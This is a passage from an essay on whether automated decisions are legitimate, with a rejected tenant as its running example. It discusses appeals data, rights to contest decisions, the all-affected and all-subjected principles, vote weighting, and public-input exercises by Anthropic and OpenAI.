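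If the landlord refuses, the tenant cannot sue him under this law. Only the attorney general can, usually after giving him 60 days to fix the problem. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the extra work in the first year, assuming it would take two-fifths of one full-time post, or two days a week. That is too little time to pursue many landlords, although a few well-chosen cases might influence the rest. The tenant keeps her existing rights, such as disputing a report under federal credit law or suing for discrimination. The law also excludes search and content moderation, so it does not help a publisher whose traffic collapses or a woman whose picture circulates on a platform. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May that a legal challenge by Grok's maker, xAI, could delay the law.

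Colorado's law falls between the two categories that Gaikwad and colleagues use to classify AI rules. An *agency duty* is an obligation that an institution's superiors check it has met. An *affected-person right* is a right that the affected person can invoke herself. The researchers examined 49 governance documents from 19 US states and interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI Leadership Council. In North Carolina, rules for identifying the AI systems that the state runs are already in force. The state's framework also directs agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but states that it creates no enforceable right. The AI-specific procedures for challenging and correcting decisions are still advisory.

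Gaikwad and colleagues use "legitimacy before protection" to describe the danger that a public list of systems may earn people's trust before anyone can force a correction. They present this as a risk to test, and note that North Carolina has assigned officials and dates to the missing steps. Agencies can also fail to carry out binding duties. Gaikwad and colleagues cite a review of public records that could verify the implementation of fewer than 40 per cent of 45 federal AI requirements.

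### Few appeals, many reversals

American health insurance shows what can happen when people have a right to appeal. Private Medicare plans refused about 3.2 million requests for advance approval of treatment in 2023, according to KFF, a health policy research organisation. Patients and their doctors appealed against 11.7 per cent of the refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7 per cent of those.

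The two percentages are consistent with two explanations. Insurers may have been wrong most of the time, and most of their errors stood because so few people appealed. If the unchallenged refusals were as weak as the challenged ones, about 2.6 million of the 3.2 million refusals would have been overturned on appeal. Alternatively, patients and doctors may have appealed when they had strong cases and accepted the other refusals. If every unchallenged refusal was correct, the insurers made only about 306,000 mistakes, or one refusal in ten.

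Even a reversal does not always mean that the first decision was careless. A doctor may have left out a scan and then sent it with the appeal. In that case, the insurer judged the original file correctly, and the patient won by adding evidence, as the tenant with good references did.

Other KFF figures for 2023 complicate the second reading. People with plans from the federal insurance marketplace appealed against fewer than 1 per cent of refused claims, and insurers upheld 56 per cent of the refusals that were appealed. If only people with the strongest cases had appealed, one might expect them to win more often than the Medicare patients, who appealed much more readily. But the marketplace claims were mostly for treatment that patients had already received, so the two groups are not very comparable. Independent doctors could settle the matter by reviewing a random sample of unchallenged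 refusals, which appeals data leave out, but an insurer has little reason to pay for this.

These figures cover all refusals, whether or not software was involved, but they suggest that people seldom appeal even in favourable conditions. A patient knows that her insurer refused her, has a contract with it and often has a doctor to argue for her. A rejected tenant has none of these advantages, so receiving few complaints should give a tenant-screening company little reassurance.

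### Does a second look make power rightful?

Abiri's case for contest begins with research by the psychologist Tom Tyler, who found that people accept even unwelcome decisions more readily when they have had a say, the authority has treated them with respect, and they can follow its reasons. If this applies to AI decisions, a good appeals process should make people more inclined to see them as rightful.

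An experiment by Kristen Vaccaro, Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios (2020) gives reason for doubt. They compared several ways of appealing automated moderation on social media with having no appeal. None of the designs made people see the decisions as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or made them feel more in control. Participants used their appeals to object to the particular decision, but also to the aims of moderation, the use of automation and the system's inconsistency. A right to contest only individual decisions would not have addressed most of those objections. The participants were platform users, and people might value an appeal more when they stand to lose a home, or when they have seen an appeal succeed.

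Perceived legitimacy would not settle the moral question in any case. Abiri cites research by Fu, Xu and Zhang (2021) in China, where respondents saw government policies, including online censorship, as more legitimate when they took proper legal form, even without independent courts or guarantees of rights. Orderly procedure can evidently make power seem more legitimate whether or not those who hold it have a right to it.

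A better argument does not depend on opinion. *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), by the legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, draws on due process, the principle that an institution must give people a fair hearing when it takes something important from them. Decision-makers who have to give reasons, and who may lose a challenge, cannot simply do as they like. Philip Pettit, whose account of arbitrary power Taylor uses, regards contest as part of democracy. He describes citizens as the law's authors when they vote and its editors when they challenge it.

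This protection may matter more to the tenant than consent. She would be sensible to choose a reviewer who could remove the stranger's eviction from her record over a consent clause she could not realistically refuse.

Lazar's distinction between how someone uses power and who may hold it leads to the objection that fair hearings cannot create a right to decide. Suppose you take over your friend's finances without asking, as in Stone and Mittelstadt's example. You then explain every investment, have an independent accountant hear her complaints, and reverse your mistakes within a week. She is much better off than she would be without the accountant. But she can still say that the money was hers to manage, and the accountant has no power to hear that complaint.

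Pettit's comparison supports the objection as much as it answers it. An editor can improve a text, but someone else has decided what it is about. In a democracy, the same citizens both write and edit the rules, whereas the tenant had no part in writing the vendor's rules. Abiri accepts this and treats contest as one of three requirements. Another is that the rules come from an institution the public already recognises as entitled to make them.

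How far a right to contest can replace consent therefore depends on what was missing. A landlord does not need applicants' permission to refuse them, but he and his vendor may not refuse someone because of another person's record. A right to contest addresses exactly that wrong, so it may be all the tenant is owed, provided it works in time.

A right to contest does less to limit the vendor's own power. If the vendor has decided that an eviction counts against people for seven years, the tenant can show that the eviction was not hers or happened eight years ago. She cannot argue that seven years is too long, because both narrow definitions take the decision-maker's rule as given. Freiesleben and colleagues explicitly hold decision-makers to their own norms and leave the norms themselves to ethical debate. The broad account would let her challenge the rule, but someone would then need the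 authority to change it. If that is a regulator or a court, its authority comes from the law that created it, and the vendor's appeals department adds nothing to that authority.

A right to contest is least useful to an applicant whom every landlord in the city has refused because they all follow the same tool. Her file may be accurate, the model may have treated her as it treats everyone like her, and each landlord may have applied his own cut-off correctly. A reviewer might find no mistake in any of the rejections. Her complaint is that all the landlords adopted the same tool, and an appeal against any one rejection does not raise that complaint.

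## Who would have to be asked instead of the users?

An applicant refused by every landlord in a city may need someone to change the vendor's rules. If the authority to change them has to come from the people they affect, we first have to work out who those people are.

Political theorists call this the boundary problem and mostly discuss it in connection with states. Goodin (2007) points out in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* that a group cannot solve it by voting, because it would first have to know who may vote. One answer is the *all-affected principle*, which gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects. Another is the *all-subjected principle*, which gives a say to everyone under the decision-maker's authority.

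Goodin prefers the all-affected principle because a rule can affect people it does not bind. If a country limits its own fishermen's catch, the limit doesn't bind foreign fishermen, but it may affect what they catch. Fung and Gray (2024) report in *The All-Affected Principle* that many theorists now apply the principle to companies and charities as well as governments.

Supporters of the all-subjected principle disagree about what it means to be subject to a decision. Andrić (2020) sets out a version on which a person should take part if and only if the decision legally binds her. Abizadeh uses coercion as the test in *The Democratic Legitimacy of Border Coercion*. He argues that border controls coerce foreigners as well as citizens, so both should be able to take part in making them. Beckman (2022), in *The Boundaries of Democracy*, extends democratic inclusion to workplaces, clubs and families.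 According to the review essay *Subjection and inclusion* (2023), his version rests on "de facto authority", roughly, authority that someone exercises in practice, whether or not they have a right to it.

### The tenant, the girl in the picture and the publisher

The two principles give different answers in three cases from earlier sections.

| | All-affected principle | All-subjected principle |
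|---|---|---|
| Rejected tenant | A say over the vendor's rules | A say over housing law, but probably not over the vendor's rules |
| Girl in an altered photograph | A say over what the app may do | A say over the law where she lives, but not over the app's rules |
| Publisher whose articles feed an AI summary | A say over how Google uses articles | Possibly a say over the rules Google sets for websites |

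The vendor's rule may keep the tenant from getting a home, but it doesn't require her to do anything. If she moved in anyway, the police would remher under property law. One could argue that this threat makes the refusal coercive, but that argument supports giving her a say over property law, not over the vendor's scoring.

The publisher is closer than the tenant to being under someone's authority. Google sets conditions for appearing in its search results, and an editor in Turkey has to work within them much as she works within Turkish law. The all-subjected principle may therefore include the publisher and leave out the tenant, although losing a home is usually worse than losing readers. The principle works better for people who are given orders than for people who are shut out, so the all-affected principle is a better guide to the tenant's complaint.

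Even that principle gives the tenant a say only over rules. If applicants could vote on who gets a particular flat, each would vote for herself. Goodin also thinks democracy has to leave some room for private life and for businesses to run their own affairs.

The girl in the photograph needs a right to refuse, which no majority can override. Even if her vote on whether the app may alter her picture counted 500 times as much as any user's, a thousand users could still outvote her. Fung and Gray describe a similar objection from the political theorist Anna Stilz, who argues that minorities may lack the votes to defend interests that justice should protect. The all-affected principle helps to show who should take part in writing the law on such pictures, but the girl should make the decision about her own.

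### When almost everyone is affected

The usual objection to the all-affected principle is that it includes too many people. Goodin accepts this, but explains that the obvious way to narrow it, giving votes only to those actually affected, fails because we would have to know the result before we could choose the voters. For example, if a vendor is deciding whether to buy eviction records from a neighbouring city, people there are affected only if it decides to buy them.

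Goodin therefore includes everyone whom any possible outcome would affect. Since almost anything could go on the agenda, he concludes that the ideal would give "virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere". He does not think this is feasible, so he suggests instead international law under which people could claim compensation when other people's decisions damage their interests. Like Nozick's treatment of the independents, this compensates people for a decision without asking them to agree to it.

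The all-subjected principle doesn't avoid the problem. In a later chapter in Fung and Gray's *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), Goodin notes that states claim a right to prosecute foreigners abroad for counterfeiting their currency or planning terrorism. If everyone whom a law claims to bind should have a vote on it, foreigners should vote on those laws too. In *On the Demos and Its Kin* (2012), Abizadeh accepts that the democratic people is in principle unbounded.

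*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that Goodin's broad reading is the only coherent one, but that it can no longer be used to draw boundaries, which is what theorists wanted it for. One reply is to count only some interests. Warren, in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, limits the principle to essential interests in self-development and self-determination. These would presumably include the tenant's interest in having somewhere to live, but not a reader's interest in getting a recipe without clicking on a link.

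Another reply is to include many people but give more influence to those with more at stake. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, argue that a person's vote should count in proportion to how much a decision affects her compared with others. They base this on personal autonomy, the idea that people should direct their own lives.

In this invented example, a city is considering a ban on rejecting tenants for evictions more than three years old.

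| | People | Stake of each | Votes if everyone has one | Votes in proportion to stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landlords, against the ban | 1,000 | 2 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Applicants with clean records, against | 2,000 | 0.5 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Applicants with old evictions, in favour | 200 | 20 | 200 | 4,000 |

With equal votes, the ban loses 3,000 to 200. With weighted votes, it wins 4,000 to 3,000. But if someone puts the stake of applicants with clean records at 1.5 instead of 0.5, the ban loses again, 5,000 to 4,000. Whoever measures the stakes could therefore decide the result.

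Theorists also disagree about how much weight each person's vote should have. Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca would give everyone the same total voting power and let them divide it among the decisions that affect them. A tenant could put all of hers into housing, while a landlord with business interests in ten cities would have to divide his among them. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey would adjust the weights according to how well off people are. Angell and Huseby reject both schemes. They deny that their own would give the rich more power, because the strength of a person's interest is not the same as the amount of money she stands to lose, and a landlord may lose more money than a tenant but still have less at stake.

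Markets tend to do the reverse of what Angell and Huseby want. Thomas Christiano, whose chapter Fung and Gray summarise, observes that the party with more at stake in a bargain typically has less power over it because its alternatives are worse. For example, a tenant who needs a flat by Friday has less bargaining power than a landlord who can wait for the next applicant.

No city is likely to run elections with weights like these. Fung and Gray mention a more modest use of the principle, which is to investigate when a decision seriously harms people who had no influence over it, even if the remedy is a right or a payment instead of a vote. Influence can also take weaker forms than voting, such as a chance to speak at a hearing or a duty on the decision-maker to study the effects on outsiders. This modest version seems the most useful for AI, because it doesn't need an exact list of voters.

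### The case for ordinary legislatures

Stone and Mittelstadt think democratic authorisation can work through institutions that already exist. They object to some people deciding for others, because this makes people unequal. They don't object to limits on what each person can do, since living with other people always involves such limits. Democracy answers their objection by giving each person equal influence over the decision.

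Stone and Mittelstadt first consider whether a decision-maker could avoid asking anybody by giving reasons that every reasonable person would accept. The philosopher John Rawls proposed a test of this kind for the basics of a constitution. Stone and Mittelstadt doubt that it can settle the details of an automated system. A tool that predicts reoffending can err toward releasing people who will commit crimes or toward detaining people who will not, and reasonable people disagree about how to balance those mistakes. A fair procedure can still produce a decision when shared reasons don't settle the question.

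The millions of people these systems judge cannot vote on every question, and representatives have more influence than the voters who elect them. Stone and Mittelstadt answer this problem with three conditions from the philosopher Niko Kolodny: voters must choose their representatives in free elections, know which policies they are voting for, and be able to contest what their representatives do. Many countries come close to meeting these conditions, so Stone and Mittelstadt would use existing legislatures and regulators rather than build new ones for AI.

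A company might object that voters and politicians know too little about machine learning. Stone and Mittelstadt could answer that expertise doesn't create a right to rule, and that legitimate power requires accepting some inefficiency. But they also want a scheme that companies might adopt, so they point to insurance. Legislators and regulators decide who may sell it, how much capital an insurer must hold, and what kinds of discrimination are unlawful, but they don't set each customer's premium. A legislature could similarly decide whether vendors may score tenants, how closely a record must match an applicant's identity, and how old an eviction can be and still count, and engineers could then choose the model.

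This division of labour is convincing as long as legislators make the choices that matter most to the people subject to the system. A law that only required vendors to be "fair" would leave vendors to decide whose mistakes count for more. Nor has a legislature authorised a use of AI it has never discussed. Treating its silence as permission would bring back the argument from tacit consent, with the legislature as the party that failed to object.

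Real elections also do not give everyone equal influence, since a vendor can hire lobbyists and a tenant usually cannot. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that legitimacy comes in degrees. Some procedures are so unequal that they authorise nothing, but an imperfect one can still confer some legitimacy. An ordinary election is a large improvement on the market for screening software, in which the tenant has no influence at all. It does less for the Turkish editor, who can vote for the legislature that regulates Google in Turkey but not for the one that governs it in the United States.

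### Can a private company be the public's agent?

Mises called owners the mandataries, or agents, of consumers, whereas Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that, for the purposes of a firm's public duties, we should treat it as an agent carrying out the public's wishes. They accept that firms pursue profit, but say the law also gives them public duties in housing, employment, education and credit, such as not discriminating.

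In economics, a *principal-agent problem* arises when an agent has its own interests and the principal cannot see what it is doing. Cofone and Strandburg think this describes automated decisions better than a spillover does, because the company also knows things that outsiders do not. The public can see who gets a flat, but not the compromises behind the score. A company in this position may avoid errors that people notice, such as accepting tenants who stop paying, and neglect errors that they don't.

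Cofone and Strandburg would use error rates to detect this. If a tool made far more mistakes of one kind than the other, or far more mistakes about one social group, the law would presume that the company must disclose more, unless it could justify the pattern. Companies often object that applicants would game the system or that competitors would steal their secrets. Cofone and Strandburg reply that a company can publish error rates without either risk, and can show more sensitive details only to a regulator.

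Cofone and Strandburg's argument supports public supervision better than it supports the company's right to decide. A principal normally appoints its agent, but nobody appointed the screening vendor on the public's behalf. A law against discrimination limits how the vendor may act but doesn't make it the public's agent, just as a speed limit doesn't make a driver a public servant. Cofone and Strandburg avoid most of this difficulty by treating the vendor as the public's agent only for "certain purposes". Within those purposes, on their view, the vendor would have to explain its errors to the public as well as to its customers.

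### Asking a sample of the public

AI companies have tried asking the public directly. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 American adults to help write principles for a chatbot. Participants voted on one another's statements and could add their own through Polis, an online tool for finding agreement between groups with different opinions. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

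In this exercise, called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic combined the statements with wide support into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. It then compared a model trained on this list with one trained on the company's own. Anthropic reported that about half of the ideas in the two lists overlapped, and that the public's list put more emphasis on impartiality and accessibility. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the one trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a test covering nine social characteristics. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, report that Anthropic later used one clause from the exercise in training a model it released. Under that clause, the model should be understanding of people with disabilities and accessible to them.

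OpenAI published a similar exercise, called collective alignment, in August 2025. More than 1,000 people from several countries ranked possible answers to difficult requests and explained their choices. OpenAI compared their views with its Model Spec and found that the two mostly agreed. Where they differed, it drafted possible changes, adopted some and declined others.

Both companies asked members of the public, not only their customers, so people who had never used the product could take part. But a representative sample contains few people with any particular complaint. If a tool had wrongly rejected one adult in a hundred, a sample of 1,000 would include about ten such people. Angell and Huseby's principle would give those ten much more weight. Without that weighting, the exercise mainly shows what people expect to want from a system that has not yet harmed them.

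Ovadya and colleagues offer a scale for how much power a company gives up in such an exercise.

| Level | Who decides |
|---|---|
| 0 | The company decides alone |
| 1 | The public makes recommendations, and the company interprets them as it likes |
| 2 | The public writes a complete rule, which takes effect unless the company vetoes or amends it under terms fixed in advance |
| 3 | The public's rule is binding |
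| 4 | A binding process starts automatically when certain conditions arise |
| 5 | The public also controls when and how such processes run |

Ovadya and colleagues put Collective Constitutional AI at level 1, because Anthropic decided afterwards what to do with the results. If Anthropic had set criteria in advance for accepting or rejecting them, the exercise might have reached level 2. OpenAI's exercise also seems to belong at level 1, since the company chose which changes to adopt. Ovadya and colleagues place the Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts at level 4, but note that the Board was not designed to represent the public. A process can therefore bind a company or give ordinary people a say without doing both. Facebook promised both with its votes, but only if turnout reached a threshold that users never came close to.

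Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Right to AI* of "participation-washing", in which an organisation invites people to take part but gives them no power to decide. They want communities to help set the aims of AI systems and the risks those systems may take. Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) write in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* that designers tend to consult users and others whom a system plainly affects, but overlook people with a less direct connection to it. They interviewed 12 such people, including data workers and activists. A publisher whose articles train or feed a model may well be in the overlooked group.

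Companies have a fair reason to start with public input that is only advisory. Ovadya and colleagues caution that making a process binding may lock in a bad decision if participants are uninformed or the process is easy to manipulate. They also think the moral case for sharing power is stronger when a decision burdens third parties who cannot reasonably opt out, and when that burden is large enough to justify the effort of sharing power. The tenant's situation fits these conditions better than most questions about a chatbot's tone, which is the kind of topic these exercises usually cover.

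*Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) proposes that citizens draft a binding AI constitution through public hearings, citizens' assemblies and online consultations. Every frontier model operating in the country would have to be trained on it. Non-users would then help write rules that companies could not quietly drop. But a legislature would have to impose the plan, so it can add to ordinary democratic authorisation but not replace it.

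### What developers promise people who are not users

For now, non-users depend largely on rules that companies write themselves. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models tells Claude to consider the interests of people other than its customers. It compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients ask for without breaking the safety codes that protect others. When Claude negotiates for a user, the constitution says it should be honest and considerate towards the other party, but not represent that party's interests. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell ChatGPT not to give out private or sensitive information about people, even if it is available somewhere online.

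These protections are valuable. An AI agent that follows Anthropic's rule could negotiate for a landlord but should not lie to the tenant. A rule inside the model also works before any harm occurs, whereas a court usually acts afterwards.

Contractors must follow safety codes written by public authorities, and a neighbour can report a breach to an inspector who does not work for the contractor. Anthropic and OpenAI write their own codes, apart from what the law requires, and can revise them without asking anyone the rules protect. In Lazar's terms, a promise to treat third parties well concerns how a company uses its power. Such a promise can restrain power that someone else has authorised, but a company cannot give itself authority by making one.

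### Governing and completing a task

In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly about how much people should ever leave to AI. Axios reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees expected humanity to hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI and thought it should in many cases. Sam Altman and Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, publicly supported human control. According to Newsweek, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest he favoured giving up human free will, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. Axios stood by its report.

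Amodei distinguished between AI governing society and AI completing a task, such as driving a car. The distinction is useful at the extremes, since asking a chatbot to plan a holiday doesn't require a public vote, and few people would accept a machine as their legislature. But a task done for one person can also be a matter of government when it affects others. A self-driving car completes a task for its passenger, but it shares the road with people who never chose it, so legislatures decide whether and how it may drive there.

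Adoption can also turn completing a task into something close to governing. A tool that ranks applicants for one landlord is completing a task. If every landlord in the city uses it, its rule about old evictions affects tenants much as a law would, even though no legislature passed it and its designers may never have meant to govern anyone. If AI should answer to democratic processes, as Amodei holds, lawmakers would then have good reason to consider a rule they could reasonably have left alone when only one landlord used it.

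### Would majorities ban what minorities need?

If the public had a say over AI, it might forbid things that only a few people value. Masley's example of the mosque illustrates this worry, which applies to elected legislatures as much as to citizens' assemblies.

The all-affected principle gives part of an answer, because it also excludes people. Jennifer Rubenstein, another contributor whom Fung and Gray discuss, calls this its "exclusive face": people whom a decision does not affect should have no influence over it. Someone who merely dislikes the idea of other people talking to chatbots would have no vote on whether they may. But this depends heavily on what counts as being affected. If disapproval counts as an interest, the majority would have a say again.

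Weighting votes by stake also helps. Angell and Huseby imagine three people and three proposals, each of which matters enormously to a different person and very little to the other two. If the two who care less always vote no, equal voting defeats all three proposals by two to one. Weighting the votes by stake lets all three pass, so each person gets what matters most to her.

Ovadya and colleagues would leave most choices about AI to individual users and use democratic processes mainly for choices that affect other people or society as a whole. This fits Stone and Mittelstadt's example of insurance, in which the legislature sets limits and lets people choose within them. A majority could still overstep its limits under either arrangement, so minorities also need rights that a vote cannot remove. Decision subjects need these rights at least as much as users do. Most voters will never claim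 welfare, for example, and might happily approve intrusive checks on those who do.

Conflicts are hardest when a minority's use of AI affects other people. A blind man may rely on AI glasses that describe the street to him, while the people he passes may not want a company to record their faces. He has far more at stake than any one passer-by, but there are thousands of them. A vote on whether to ban the glasses would force a choice between his independence and their privacy. A legislature could instead allow the glasses and require the maker to delete the images at once, which would protect most of what each side cares about.
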